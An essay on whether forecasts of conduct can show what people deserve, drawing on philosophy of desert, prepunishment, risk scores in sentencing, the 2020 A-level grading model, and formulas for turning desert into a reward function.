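Past decisions are a doubtful guide to what applicants deserve, even after a statistician removes the racial bias. A firm could instead forecast what each applicant will do, and treat a favorable forecast as a sign that the applicant deserves the job. Banks, prisons and courts already forecast conduct. But most philosophers think people deserve things only for what they have already done or become. On that view, nobody deserves anything just because a model predicts that they will behave well or badly.

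### The temporality principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this view the Temporality Principle. Under this principle, someone who deserves a thing because of some feature must already have that feature when they begin to deserve it. They can receive what they deserve later. If the government took too much tax from someone's wages last year and sends out refunds on April 1, she deserves hers throughout March, because she has already overpaid.

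The principle explains why it seems wrong to punish someone for a burglary he has not yet committed. Critics of the principle could answer that he already has a relevant feature, because he is someone who will commit a burglary. But that reasoning implies that next year's marathon winner already deserves her medal, so the critics need better examples.

In one of Fred Feldman's two examples, a soldier volunteers for a suicide mission and the army gives him a medal before he leaves. He seems to deserve it, although he hasn't yet made the sacrifice. Mulligan replies that it depends on the soldier. A master sergeant with 25 years' service and a reputation for courage deserves the medal, but a private fresh from boot camp, whom the officers hardly know, may not. If the sergeant unexpectedly survives, nobody thinks the army made a mistake, which suggests that it was honouring courage he already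 had.

In *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?*, Kaiserman changes the case so that the soldier backs out at the last minute. Many people would feel that he never deserved the medal, even if he had sincerely meant to go. This is an objection to the view that the medal rewards his intention. It is a weaker objection to Mulligan's view, because a man can sincerely intend to go and still lack the courage.

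In Feldman's other example, two children have suffered equally from illness, but one will recover and the other will die. A charity can grant only one of them a wish. The dying child seems to deserve it because of what will happen to him. Mulligan answers that two equally innocent children deserve equal welfare, and the forecast only shows which of them will otherwise get less. Similarly, a court compensating an injured bricklayer has to forecast what he would have earned, but he deserves the money because of the injury. A forecast can help work out how to give people what they deserve without being the reason they deserve it.

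Saul Smilansky also replied to Feldman, though mainly about responsibility. *The connection between responsibility and desert* (Smilansky 1996) distinguishes two ways in which responsibility can be a condition for desert. For cases like the sick child's, Smilansky uses the idea of negative responsibility. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people who fall below some baseline through no fault of their own can deserve help for that reason. This doesn't settle the question of timing, which Smilansky takes up in his work on punishment.

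### Punishing people before they offend

In 1992 the philosopher Christopher New argued that it could be right to punish someone for a crime they have not yet committed. In Kaiserman's version of New's example, a sheriff knows that Algy will break the speed limit on a remote road tomorrow, and that no one will be able to punish him afterwards. The sheriff jails him for a night. The next morning Algy goes free and speeds, as predicted.

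The obvious objection is that Algy is innocent when he goes to jail. New and Kaiserman reply that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, since they are asking why a past crime should make someone deserve punishment when a certain future crime doesn't. Smilansky answers that Algy still has a "window of moral opportunity" in which he could choose not to speed, and that punishing him now fails to respect this. New thinks that waiting would be an empty gesture if we know he won't change his mind.

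Kaiserman adds that if Algy owned a time machine, he would in some sense be able to go back and prevent his past offences, but that nobody would think this a reason not to punish him for them. The argument is less convincing when applied to a driver who only has to lift his foot off the accelerator, because treating him as someone who decides for himself seems to include letting him decide.

Smilansky also thinks the issue creates trouble for compatibilists such as Roemer. *Smilansky's alleged refutation of compatibilism* (Beebee 2008) sets out his argument. If everything people do were determined and completely predictable, we could know that a woman will commit a crime next week, and that she will do it freely and so be responsible for it. Compatibilists would then have no strong principled objection to punishing her today. Stephen Kearns replied that prepunishment is so bizarre that almost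 anybody can resist it, and *Prepunishment for compatibilists* (Smilansky 2008) responds to him.

Even if New and Kaiserman are right, they give little support to courts that want to use risk scores. Kaiserman holds that punishment requires knowledge beyond reasonable doubt, and thinks the conditions for permissible prepunishment are unlikely ever to arise. Suppose a model labels 100 people high risk and 70 of them would go on to offend. A court that punished all 100 in advance would punish 30 people who would not have offended.

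Some punishments for attempted crimes may already be prepunishment. In *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, Greene (2022) imagines that detectives follow John to his ex-wife's house and arrest him as he approaches with a gun. A court can convict him of attempted murder even though he has not attacked anyone. For that conviction, the Model Penal Code, which many American states draw on, requires an intention to kill and a "substantial step" towards doing it, such as lying in wait.

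Greene describes two readings of the conviction. The court may be punishing John for what he would have done, in which case his intention and his drive to the house are only evidence. Or it may be punishing him for forming the intention and acting on it, which he has already done. The Code excuses people who voluntarily give up their plan, which fits the first reading. But one could also say that people who stop in time have done wrong but no longer need punishment. Greene thinks both readings are plausible, and so some real convictions are probably prepunishment. On either reading, though, the prosecution has to prove what John himself intended and did, so a score calculated from his age and postcode would not be enough.

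### Deserving a chance

David Schmidtz argues in *How to Deserve* that philosophers have concentrated on rewards and overlooked opportunities. A new employee who gets a surprisingly good offer may vow to work hard to deserve it, and nobody tells her it's too late. Or suppose two students win scholarships. One works hard and gets excellent grades, while the other parties through her first year until the college expels her for cheating. Schmidtz thinks the first student deserved the opportunity more, even if the college picked both of them through a clerical error.

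Schmidtz makes two claims about a firm that hires an applicant called Jane. The first is that, a year later, she can deserve the chance she got because of what she did with it. The second is that she can already deserve it on the day the firm hires her, if she is someone who will do the job well when given the chance. Schmidtz calls the second judgment essentially a prediction. If he is right, a hiring forecast could be an estimate of what an applicant deserves, and the firm could check that estimate after a year.

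However, the firm would have to forecast the right thing. Schmidtz says that if Jane fails through no fault of her own, nobody can hold it against her. He compares her to salt that someone means to drop into water but drops into olive oil. The salt doesn't dissolve, but it is still soluble. Nadia, whose colleagues at the furniture wholesaler withheld the files she needed, never got the chance her employer meant to give her. A model that predicted she would leave within a year would have been correct, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that she didn't deserve the chance. The firm also doesn't know how the applicants it rejects would have done, and some of them may have deserved a chance just as much.

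Mulligan denies that later conduct can make anyone deserving. He calls Schmidtz's two students June and Madison and adds Tyler, a better applicant who lost his scholarship because of the clerical error. Mulligan thinks it would be odd to tell Tyler that June turned out to deserve his scholarship because she used it well. In his view, Tyler deserved it, and it is good that June didn't waste an opportunity she hadn't deserved. He agrees that scholarships are for future achievement, so a brilliant student who suffers brain damage after leaving school no longer deserves one. But he holds that students must already have the traits that will support that achievement.

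In a related criticism reported by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Celello (2009) argues that if Jane deserves the job today, some fact about her today must make this true, and it is doubtful that her performance next year could be that fact. Schmidtz points out that later events often settle whether an earlier statement was true, as when someone says that Jane will get married and she does. This shows that a prediction can be true before anyone can check it, but it doesn't explain what makes Jane deserving in the meantime. Schmidtz's comparison with salt explains this better, since salt is soluble before anyone puts it in water. But then Jane's existing character and abilities make her deserving, which is close to Mulligan's view.

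The remaining disagreement affects how training data should be labelled. Suppose Madison was honest and diligent when she won her scholarship, but her personality changed at college. Mulligan would say that she deserved the award at the time but doesn't deserve to have it renewed. On Schmidtz's view, her conduct at college shows that she wasn't worthy of the opportunity. A college that trains a model on first-year results would therefore be labelling her correctly if Schmidtz is right, but misleadingly if Mulligan is.

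### Sentences and risk scores

Schmidtz does not extend his account to punishment. If an innocent man goes to prison and becomes a criminal because people treat him like one, the original punishment looks worse. So a desertist can consistently allow a firm to hire based on a forecast but forbid a judge to sentence based on one.

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) describes the case of Brisha Borden. In 2014, when she was 18, she and a friend tried to ride away on a child's bicycle and scooter, but dropped them when a woman ran after the pair. Police arrested the two for burglary and petty theft of items worth $80. A risk-assessment program rated Borden a high risk for future crime, but two years later she faced no new charges. Even if the rating had been right, she would not have deserved a harsher penalty for taking the bicycle.

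The same fact can raise an offender's risk score and reduce the punishment they deserve. Young offenders reoffend more often than older ones, so being 18 tends to raise a risk score, but many people think a teenager is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. A judge who adds months because of the score and takes some off because of the offender's youth is counting age both against and for the offender, which is coherent only if the judge keeps preventing crime separate from giving deserved punishment.

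In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores that predict reoffending, for example when deciding whether someone could be supervised safely in the community. But it ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. A judge who has seen a high score may find it hard to ignore when making those decisions.

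A utilitarian has less reason to want this separation. *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* quotes Petersen's 2014 observation that if a brain scan suggests an offender is likely to commit new crimes, utilitarians have a reason to punish him more harshly. That could be a good reason to keep him in custody, but it doesn't show that he deserves to be there. Kaiserman goes further and denies that detaining someone to avert a future threat is punishment at all, because there is no crime for it to punish.

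Castillo (2026) describes a study which found that similarly accurate models for predicting reoffending can rate the same prison inmate differently. This makes the scores look less like facts about the offender. Suppose two models are each right about 70 of 100 inmates but disagree about 20. For those 20, the rating depends on which model the prison bought, and nobody deserves better or worse treatment because of that. The researchers recommend using the lower risk rating when in doubt. This seems sensible, though the prison will probably also miss some people who do reoffend.

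Prisons also use forecasts after sentencing. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan planned to begin testing on December 1, 2026, a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels. The state began working on it in 2025 with Recidiviz, a technology non-profit. According to figures the state cited, assaults on American prison staff rose by 77% between 2019 and 2024, and assaults between prisoners rose by 54%. Officials expect the new system to predict violence about 30% more accurately than the current one, but their announcement did not explain how they calculated this.

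The pilot doesn't change anyone's sentence, but prisoners at higher levels have less freedom of movement and less access to job training and college courses. If a prisoner loses a college place because of violence he has not committed, the loss will still feel like a penalty even if the decision is called "classification". The state can defend moving him to a higher level as a safety measure, but it then has a reason to impose only the restrictions that safety requires and to find another way for him to take the course.

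A court can also use software to review past sentences. *AI-Powered Resentencing* describes a project that searches individual prison sentences for people serving excessive terms for non-serious offences, and recommends their cases to public defenders and district attorneys. This comes much closer to estimating what people deserve than forecasting does. Its limits depend on how it defines "excessive". If the models compare each sentence with the usual one for that crime, they can find a man who got twenty years when others got five, but they can't detect when the usual sentence is itself too long.

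Parole is the hardest case to classify because it is partly an opportunity. In a footnote, Schmidtz credits George Rainbolt with suggesting that a prisoner who intends to repeat a violent crime is undeserving of parole as well as dangerous. This suggestion depends on an intention the prisoner already has. A man whom a model rates as dangerous because of his age and neighbourhood may have no such intention, so the parole board would need to justify denying him parole on grounds of public safety alone.

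### Loans

Banks have good reasons to forecast repayment, but it is doubtful whether anyone deserves a loan. Suppose two shopkeepers apply for one.

| | Would manage the loan responsibly | No outside disaster | Expected to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leila | 90% | 70% | 63% |
| Martin | 75% | 95% | 71% |

The last column multiplies the other two, assuming they are independent. Leila is more reliable, but her shop is in a town where the main factory may close. On Schmidtz's account, she has the stronger claim to a chance, because a factory closure would not be her fault. The bank has a better reason to lend to Martin, because it would lose its money if Leila failed, even through bad luck.

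A desertist could say the bank should choose Leila anyway. The argument would be more persuasive if a loan were a prize, but the bank expects its money back, and so do the people whose savings it lends. And if Leila's shop closes, the loan will leave her in debt, even if she deserved to succeed.

Past conduct doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a woman has repaid every debt for twenty years and then loses her income. She deserves her reputation for honesty, and a credit agency would wrong her by falsely reporting missed payments. But the bank can refuse her a large new loan without denying that she is honest, for much the same reason that the student with brain damage doesn't get the scholarship.

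Considering what people deserve makes more sense in a scheme that exists to give people a start, such as a charity that makes small loans to first-time traders. The charity could reasonably prefer Leila and accept the higher risk of losing its money. But if the lender is an ordinary bank, Zhang and colleagues' loan example is a poor example of a decision about what people deserve. Applicants whom the bank misjudges because of their race can still object without showing that they deserved the money.

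### Jobs

Desert applies better to jobs, if the firm separates the skill an applicant already has from the output it expects. Suppose two bookkeepers each score 85% on a test of reconciling accounts. One lives ten minutes from the office and the other ninety, and a model predicts an 80% chance that the first will stay for a year and a 60% chance that the second will. As with the applicants who plan to start a family, the firm may care about this difference, but a model that aims at what people deserve should give both bookkeepers the same score.

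According to Schmidtz, David Miller thinks past performance matters in hiring only as evidence of a person's present qualities. If Miller is right, a firm should discount an applicant's poor year among hostile colleagues, because it is weak evidence of her skill.

"Skill already held" should include the ability to learn. A young applicant who has never kept accounts may still learn new systems quickly, and people commonly say that such an applicant deserves a chance. Mulligan can agree, because the applicant already has that ability. A senior employee who applies for the same post may have a different claim, based on years of good work for the firm. A forecast can be evidence of how well each would do the job, but it can't determine whether the firm owes the senior employee a reward. If the firm wants to reward past service, it has to decide how much weight to give it relative to ability.

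### The 2020 A-levels

The most public dispute over a forecast of this kind concerned exam grades. In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's A-levels, the exams that determine many university places in England, because of the coronavirus pandemic. The exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject and to rank the students within each grade. It then ran a statistical model to stop results from rising far above those of earlier years.

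For large enough classes, the model used the teachers' rankings but not their grades. It began by estimating what share of students at school j should get grade k:

Pkj = (1 − rj)Ckj + rj(Ckj + qkj − pkj).

Here C is the share of the school's earlier students who got that grade in the subject. The term q is the share of this year's students that the model predicted would get it, based on their previous exam results, and p is the same prediction for the earlier students. The term r is the proportion of this year's students whose previous results Ofqual could match.

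Suppose 10% of earlier students at a school got an A*, the top grade. The model would have predicted 12% for them and predicts 15% for this year's class, and Ofqual has matched everyone. The class then gets 10 + 15 − 12 = 13% A*s, or about three in a class of 25. A student whom the teachers ranked fourth would probably miss out. If 20% of earlier students at the school had got an A*, the figure would be 23%, and the same student with the same work would probably get one. (Ofqual then made further adjustments to keep national results stable.)

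Students received their results on August 13. Ofqual reported that 39.1% of the grades, about 280,000, were lower than teachers had submitted. Most had dropped by one grade, but 3.3% of all grades had dropped by two and 0.2% by three. Only 2.2% had gone up. Students in very small classes kept their teachers' grades, which favoured private schools because they have more such classes. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2.0 at comprehensives.

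After days of protests, the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades on August 17. Students got their teachers' grade, or the model's if it was higher. The share of A and A* grades in England rose to 38.1%, compared with 27.6% under the model and 25.2% in 2019.

Many students complained that the model was inaccurate or biased towards private schools. They also had an objection that would have applied even to a perfectly accurate model. An exam grade is supposed to be for answers that a student wrote, and these students had not been allowed to write any. The model instead based their grades partly on work by older students at the same school. Grading students this way conflicts with the temporality principle and with Feinberg's requirement that people deserve things because of facts about themselves.

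The students were in much the same position as an athlete whose competition is cancelled. She can say she deserved the chance to compete, but not that she deserved the medal, because nobody knows whether she would have won. The students could likewise say they deserved a chance to sit the exams. Ofqual did offer exams that autumn, but too late for most students who wanted to start university on time. Napoletano's view that grades are measurements leads to a similar complaint, since a prediction of what a thermometer would have read is not a measurement of the temperature.

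The teachers' grades were also forecasts, and generous ones, but teachers could base them on each student's own essays and practice exams. Using them instead therefore came closer to grading what students had done, though it made grades somewhat harder to compare with those from other years.

### Changing the surroundings

One way to decide whether something should be allocated by desert is to imagine the person staying the same while her circumstances change. If a student moves to a school with worse past results, her work is no worse, so her grade should not fall. An offender's penalty should not rise because crime has gone up in his neighbourhood. If a bookkeeper's prospective colleagues turn out to be hostile, she is still as good a bookkeeper. In these cases, a model that aims at desert should ignore the change, even if using it would make a forecast more accurate.

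Loans and prison security levels are different. A bank should consider that the factory in Leila's town may close, and a prison should consider whether a man's new cellmate has threatened him. Desert can still limit what these institutions do to people, but their models should not predict it.

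## Turning desert into a reward function

Even if a firm knew exactly what each employee deserved, it would still have to decide what to do when it couldn't afford to give everyone that much. A reward function has to assign a number to every possible outcome, including those in which someone gets less than they deserve. Philosophers have proposed several formulas for these numbers, and the formulas give different answers even in a case with only two people.

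### Four ways to divide a shortage

Many of the formulas began as repairs to utilitarianism, which gives no reason to prefer 25 units of welfare each for two equally deserving people over 50 for one and nothing for the other. Fred Feldman tried to fix this by adjusting the value of welfare according to how much the person receiving it deserves. Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit*, reports a criticism that Feldman mixed the idea that welfare is worth more when it goes to more deserving people with the idea that what people get should fit what they deserve.

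In the rules below, w is what a person gets and d is what they deserve, in the same units. Each of the first three rules assigns every person a score, and the best outcome is the one with the highest total.

- **Multiplier:** the score is w × d.
- **Absolute fit:** the score is w − |d − w|, which is what the person gets minus the gap between that and what they deserve.
- **Squared fit:** the score is w − (d − w)², so large gaps count for much more than small ones.
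- **Proportional shares:** what two people get must be in the same ratio as what they deserve. Hurka (2014), in a review of *The Geometry of Desert*, traces this rule to Aristotle.

Suppose Smith deserves a bonus of 10, Jones deserves 20, and the firm has only 15 to give. This case is invented, and the answers follow from the formulas by arithmetic.

| Rule | Smith gets | Jones gets |
|---|---|---|
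| Multiplier | 0 | 15 |
| Absolute fit | Anything from 0 to 10 | The rest |
| Squared fit | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Proportional shares | 5 | 10 |

Under the multiplier, moving a unit from Smith to Jones always adds 10 points, however much Jones already has. Even if the firm had 30, enough to pay both in full, it would give Jones everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the rule because of a similar case, in which Jones already has five times what she deserves and Smith has nothing, yet the rule still favours Jones.

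Under absolute fit, each unit given to someone who has less than they deserve adds two points, one for welfare and one for closing the gap. The total is the same whichever of these people gets the unit, so Smith could get everything he deserves or nothing. A policy trained on this rule might settle on either outcome, depending on chance events in training.

Squared fit leaves Smith and Jones equally short, by 7.5 each, but Smith gets a quarter of what he deserves and Jones gets nearly two-thirds. Proportional shares would give each of them half of what they deserve. If the firm had 10 or less, squared fit would give Smith nothing.

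Arrhenius defends the idea behind squaring, that closing a gap matters more when the gap is larger, though he doesn't discuss squaring itself. He proves that, given a few other assumptions, this idea favours equal shares for equally deserving people. Absolute fit doesn't favour equal shares. If Smith and Jones both deserved 10, it would rank giving one 5 and the other 10 as highly as giving each 7.5.

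Another of Arrhenius's tests also counts against squared fit. Suppose the firm has one unit left and can give it to someone who has 1 and deserves 2, or to someone who has 99 and deserves 100. Both are one unit short, so both fit rules rank the two options equally. Arrhenius thinks the unit should go to the first person, who has only half of what she deserves. A developer could get this result by dividing each squared gap by what the person deserves, making the penalty (d − w)²/d. With 15 units, that change also gives Smith 5 and Jones 10, the same as proportional shares. But this formula is undefined for anyone who deserves zero.

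Squared fit also depends on the units. If the firm had plenty of money, it would score highest under the formula by paying everyone half a unit more than they deserve, because a small overpayment raises w by more than it raises the squared gap. Half a unit is £500 if the firm counts in thousands of pounds and 50p if it counts in pounds. A weight on the squared term would fix this, but somebody would have to choose it.

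These differences matter less when the 15 units come as a single job that can't be divided. The multiplier and both fit rules would then give the job to Jones. Only the proportional rule suggests a different result, perhaps a lottery in which Jones has a two-in-three chance. So the choice of formula affects pay, fines and sentences more than it affects who gets an interview.

Philosophers have not agreed on an equation. Kershnar and Tooley (2022), in *The Mathematics of Desert*, list principles that a correct equation must satisfy and use them to argue for their own set of equations. Some philosophers would reject the whole approach. According to the Stanford entry, a person can believe in a duty to give people what they deserve while denying that it makes sense to put a value on a whole outcome. The two views differ when Smith already has the 10 he deserves and Jones has only 5. A policy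 that maximised squared fit would take 7.5 from Smith and give it to Jones. A firm that thought it owed Smith his bonus would need a constraint that forbids this, whatever the effect on the total.

### Kagan's mountains

The philosopher Shelly Kagan has gone furthest in working out what such formulas could look like. His book *The Geometry of Desert* (2012), which contains 203 graphs, is about moral desert, the level of welfare people deserve for their virtue or vice, but a firm could use curves of the same shape to set bonuses.

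Each graph shows a person's welfare along the bottom and, up the side, how good it is from the standpoint of desert that they have it. The line peaks at exactly what the person deserves and falls away on both sides, like a mountain. In absolute fit, the penalty for a gap is the same on both sides, but Kagan thinks the two slopes usually differ. If a very virtuous person can't get exactly what she deserves, he thinks it is better for her to get a little too much than a little too little. If a vicious person deserves to suffer, he thinks too much suffering is better than too little. He calls this "bell motion", because the mountains tilt like a swinging bell as people become more deserving. The Stanford entry puts the switch from favoring too little welfare to favoring too much at zero desert, while Hurka reads Kagan as thinking that slightly virtuous people should also get too little rather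 than too much. A developer would also have to choose where this switch happens.

Each feature of the mountains corresponds to something in a reward function.

| Feature | In a reward function | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the peak | The target, d | How much the policy tries to give |
| Left slope | Penalty for each unit too little | Who goes short |
| Right slope | Penalty for each unit too much | Who gets any surplus |
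| Curved sides | Penalties that grow faster than the gap | Whether people share a shortage |
| Bell motion | Penalties that change with d | Whether the most deserving come first |
| Height of the peak | A fixed bonus for each person | Nothing, if desert and the group of people are fixed |

The height doesn't affect which option scores best, because it only adds a fixed number to someone's score. The height would matter if the policy could change what people deserve.

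The slopes matter a lot when a decision-maker is unsure what someone deserves. Suppose a court thinks an offender is equally likely to deserve one, two, three, four or five years in prison. If each extra year is as bad as each missing year, the best sentence is three years. If each missing year is three times as bad as each extra year, as bell motion might suggest for a vicious offender, the best sentence is four years. If each extra year is three times as bad as each missing year, the best sentence is two years.

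Hurka thinks many people would object to bell motion here, because punishing even a bad person too much seems more unjust than punishing him too little. He expects Kagan to reply that these people are reacting to the suffering itself, which is bad whether or not anyone deserves it. If that reply is right, the court's reward function needs a separate penalty for suffering, since the slopes alone would produce longer sentences than even Kagan might want. Kagan would presumably accept this, because his theory covers only value from the standpoint of desert. But adding terms can count the same thing twice. Malcai and Segev, in *The Imperialism of Desert*, contrast the common view that welfare and equality are separate from desert with the view that they matter only because of desert. On the second view, a reward function that already measures desert correctly shouldn't have another term for equality.

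A review of *The Geometry of Desert* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two problems that would also affect training. One is vagueness, since what a person deserves may be a range, such as two to three years. The mountain should then have a flat top, which is easy to build into a reward function.

The other, harder problem is that a little punishment may be worse than none. After the Second World War, West German courts gave some people who had taken part in the Holocaust very lenient sentences. On Kagan's graphs, a short sentence is better than none because it moves the offender closer to what he deserves. The reviewer doubts this, since a token punishment can make a mockery of justice and make the matter seem settled. If so, the line should fall before it rises as the sentence gets longer, and a policy that improved its score by small steps could get stuck at no punishment.

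### Comparing one person with another

Each mountain covers only one person. Many people also care how one person's treatment compares with another's, and would object if Smith got his whole bonus while Jones, who deserved more, got only half of hers. Philosophers call this comparative desert. On the traditional account, people should get shares in proportion to what they deserve, but Kagan rejects this account.

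He asks us to suppose that one person is twice as virtuous as another, and that the less virtuous person is suffering 10 units of pain that nobody can relieve. To keep the ratio, the more virtuous person would have to suffer 20. Or suppose one person deserves zero units of happiness and has zero. The ratio is then satisfied whether the other person has 10 units or a million.

Hurka replies that a defender of proportion can call the first outcome the worst division rather than the best, and can decline to say how much happiness for a good person would match a given amount of suffering for a bad one. This seems reasonable in philosophy, but training a policy requires a score for those cases too, so a developer would have to supply numbers that the theory leaves out.

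Under Kagan's own rule, comparative desert is satisfied when everyone loses the same amount of value relative to their peak. Suppose Smith's peak is at 10 units and Jones's is at 20. Smith loses 2 points for each unit he is short, and Jones loses 3, because she deserves more. With 15 units to share, giving everything to Jones produces the smallest total loss, with Smith losing 20 points and Jones 15. Equal losses require giving Smith 1 unit and Jones 14, so that each loses 18 points.

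A reward function could combine the two aims by subtracting both the total loss and λ times the difference between the losses, where λ is a weight. In this example, the policy gives Jones everything when λ is below 0.2 and switches to 1 and 14 when λ is above 0.2. Hurka counts such conflicts against Kagan's view. When the total is fixed, a theory based on proportion yields the same result whether people are considered separately or compared.

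He also objects that Kagan's rule can favour the virtuous too heavily. Suppose one person deserves five times as much as another. If the less deserving person is stuck with half of what she deserves, the rule requires the other to fall short by the same amount. He then gets 90% of what he deserves, which is nine times as much as she has.

A large weight on comparison can also reward making one person worse off when nobody benefits. Suppose Jones is stuck at 14, with a loss of 18 points, while Smith has exactly the 10 he deserves. If λ is above 1, the policy scores better by taking 9 units from Smith and throwing them away, because his loss then matches hers. Kagan treats comparative desert as one value among others, so he need not endorse this. A developer could rule it out by using a smaller weight or forbidding changes that help nobody.

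### When the decisions contain errors

Developers often add a penalty for mistakes that fall more heavily on one group than another. In *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, Cangiotti and Loi (2022) offer a proof that a theory of who deserves what doesn't imply such a penalty.

Cangiotti and Loi use the example of a criminal court. Justice requires the court to acquit the innocent and convict the guilty. Their test of fairness, a version of equalised odds, requires that defendants who deserve the same verdict have the same chance of getting it, whatever their group. They call every feature other than desert morally arbitrary, and they ask whether a court can be fair to all the groups that such features define.

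Let X = 1 if the facts that lead the court to acquit are in place, and X = 0 if they aren't. These facts include the evidence, but also anything else that affects the verdict, such as the defendant's tone of voice or whether the judge is hungry. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. The court acquits everyone with X = 1 and convicts everyone with X = 0.
2. If the court sometimes convicts innocent people, some innocent defendants have X = 0.
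3. X is not the same thing as innocence, so it is morally arbitrary.
4. Innocent defendants with X = 1 are certain to go free, while those with X = 0 are certain to be convicted.
5. So the court is unfair to a morally arbitrary group.

The same reasoning applies to guilty defendants whom the court acquits. Cangiotti and Loi conclude that a procedure can be fair to every group only if it is perfect, treats everybody the same, or leaves the result to chance.

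The proof assumes that the facts fully determine the verdict, but the unfairness remains without this assumption. Suppose a court acquits 90% of defendants when the evidence against them is weak and 20% when it is strong. Innocent people who face strong evidence are still acquitted less often than innocent people who face weak evidence. To be fair to both, the court would have to ignore the evidence.

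The argument depends mostly on the demand for fairness to every possible group. Being fair to a few groups is much easier, as Cangiotti and Loi acknowledge. In their example, 2,000 of 6,000 men and 500 of 4,000 women are guilty, and the court convicts 75% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent of each sex. This is fair to men and women by their definition, but 48% of the women it convicts are innocent, compared with 21% of the men, because a smaller share of the women were guilty.

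The group with X = 0 is also odd, because it is simply everyone the court convicts, so of course innocent people in it do worse than other innocent people. One could object that X isn't arbitrary, because in a decent court it is closely related to innocence. Cangiotti and Loi answer that convicting people because of their sex would be unfair even if sex were related to guilt. This is true, but unlike sex, a witness's statement seems a proper basis for a verdict even when it turns out to be mistaken.

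Explaining that difference requires a theory of which features are objectionable, and knowing who is innocent doesn't provide one. Cangiotti and Loi want readers to draw this conclusion, which is persuasive even if the strict definition of fairness is not. A developer who adds a fairness penalty therefore has to choose the groups and the penalty's weight on some other basis, such as a history of discrimination.

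### Desert as an incentive

All these rules treat people's conduct as fixed, but a firm that rewards evening study will probably get more of it. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, described an interpretation of desert based entirely on this effect. On this interpretation, saying that someone deserves a reward for a service means that rewarding her is useful because it encourages her and others to provide similar services. The Stanford entry notes that Sidgwick may not have held this view, and may have meant only that people who believe all conduct is determined would have to accept it.

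If this interpretation were right, a reward function wouldn't need a term for desert. A developer could score a policy by the good it does, including the good behaviour it encourages. But this scoring could favour punishing an innocent man if his punishment would have good consequences. In E. F. Carritt's 1947 version of the case, a cruel crime has become common and the police can't catch any of the criminals, so it might be useful to hang someone innocent whom everyone believes to be guilty. The scoring could also favour sparing a popular man who deserves punishment for a crime, because if nobody believes he did it, punishing him might only cause anger.

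Rawls, who made Carritt's example famous, answered that utilitarians should ask which institutions to have, and that giving officials the power to frame innocent people would be extremely dangerous. This is a good reason not to give them that power, but it makes the objection to hanging the man depend on the risk of abuse and discovery. Most people think the hanging would be wrong even if nobody ever found out.

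Deterrence depends on what the public believes, so a policy trained to reduce crime would earn as much reward from a convincing false conviction as from a true one. A developer could subtract 100 points for each innocent person punished, but the policy would still punish an innocent person whenever the expected deterrence was worth more than 100 points. Someone who thinks that desert forbids such punishment would want a fixed rule against it instead of a penalty.

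### Effort and gaming

In hiring, the incentive is less sinister, but it can encourage the wrong behavior. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan studied this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* In their model, a person divides limited effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the results, such as test scores, and announces a rule that turns them into an overall score. The person then does whatever raises that score most.

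Suppose a firm judges bookkeepers by a test and a portfolio of past work, and applicants can spend their time in three ways.

| Ten hours of | Test | Portfolio |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | +6 | +5 |
| Memorising leaked questions | +10 | 0 |
| Copying other people's work | 0 | +10 |

If only the test counts, memorising is the best use of an applicant's time. If the test and the portfolio count equally, ten hours of studying earn 11 points and ten hours of either kind of cheating earn 10, so applicants study. The firm gets honest effort by changing the weights, without having to detect cheating.

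This doesn't always work. Suppose ten hours of studying added only 3 points to the portfolio. An applicant could match those results with six hours of memorising and three of copying, and have an hour left over. Whatever weights the firm chooses, applicants do better by cheating than by studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the general obstacle. They also show that if any reasonable rule can encourage a given kind of effort, a simple weighted sum can too, so a firm in this position gains nothing from a more complicated formula. It needs different evidence, such as a supervised test.

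In the model, the best rule for measuring applicants can also differ from the best rule for motivating them. If nobody cheated, the test alone might fully measure an applicant's skill, and a system trained on old files would give the portfolio no weight. Once applicants learned this, they would have a reason to memorise leaked questions, and the test would stop measuring skill. A firm that estimated desert from past records would face the same risk as soon as it announced its rule.

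Kleinberg and Raghavan let the evaluator decide which activities to encourage, so the firm would still need a view about what makes people deserving. It would also need to consider differences between applicants, because weights that encourage Nadia to study may encourage a rich applicant to cheat if he can buy a portfolio in an hour.

### Policies that change what people deserve

Fit rules reward a small gap between what people get and what they deserve. A policy can close that gap by changing what people get or, though no one intends this, by changing what they deserve. *Deservingness Transfers* (Skarsaune, 2019) raises a problem for theories that value this kind of fit. Suppose Smith deserves 10 and has 5. Under absolute fit, his score is 0. If his manager gives him only dull work, so that he achieves less and comes to deserve just 5, his score rises to 5 although he is no better off.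 A policy that assigns both work and bonuses could learn to do this.

The developer could prevent it by fixing each person's desert before the policy acts, but then someone who works hard during the year gets no credit for that work. The multiplier creates the opposite incentive, to make people more deserving, but it still gives Jones everything.

Selection for colleges and jobs can change what people deserve on a much larger scale. In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) model a college that admits people on merit, generation after generation. The population is split into two groups of equal size, and each member is either qualified or unqualified. The college has places for a fraction α of the population. It admits qualified people first, and equally qualified people have the same chance of a place whichever group they belong to. Those who attend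 have a probability p of being qualified in the next generation. Qualified people who don't attend have a much smaller chance of staying qualified, and unqualified people who don't attend remain unqualified.

If the groups face the same conditions, they end up equal on average, with a share αp of each group qualified. When the college has places for 30% of people and p is 0.9, that share is 27%. Luck can still make the groups unequal for a time, especially when they are small and places are scarce. With ten people in each group and places for 10%, nearly all the qualified people can come from one group. Pokharel and colleagues suggest this is more relevant to promotions and prestigious fellowships than to university admissions.

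Gaps also last longer when the college is more effective. With places for 30% and p at 0.9, the model's equations imply that the expected gap halves in about five generations. With p at 0.99, halving it would take about 48 generations.

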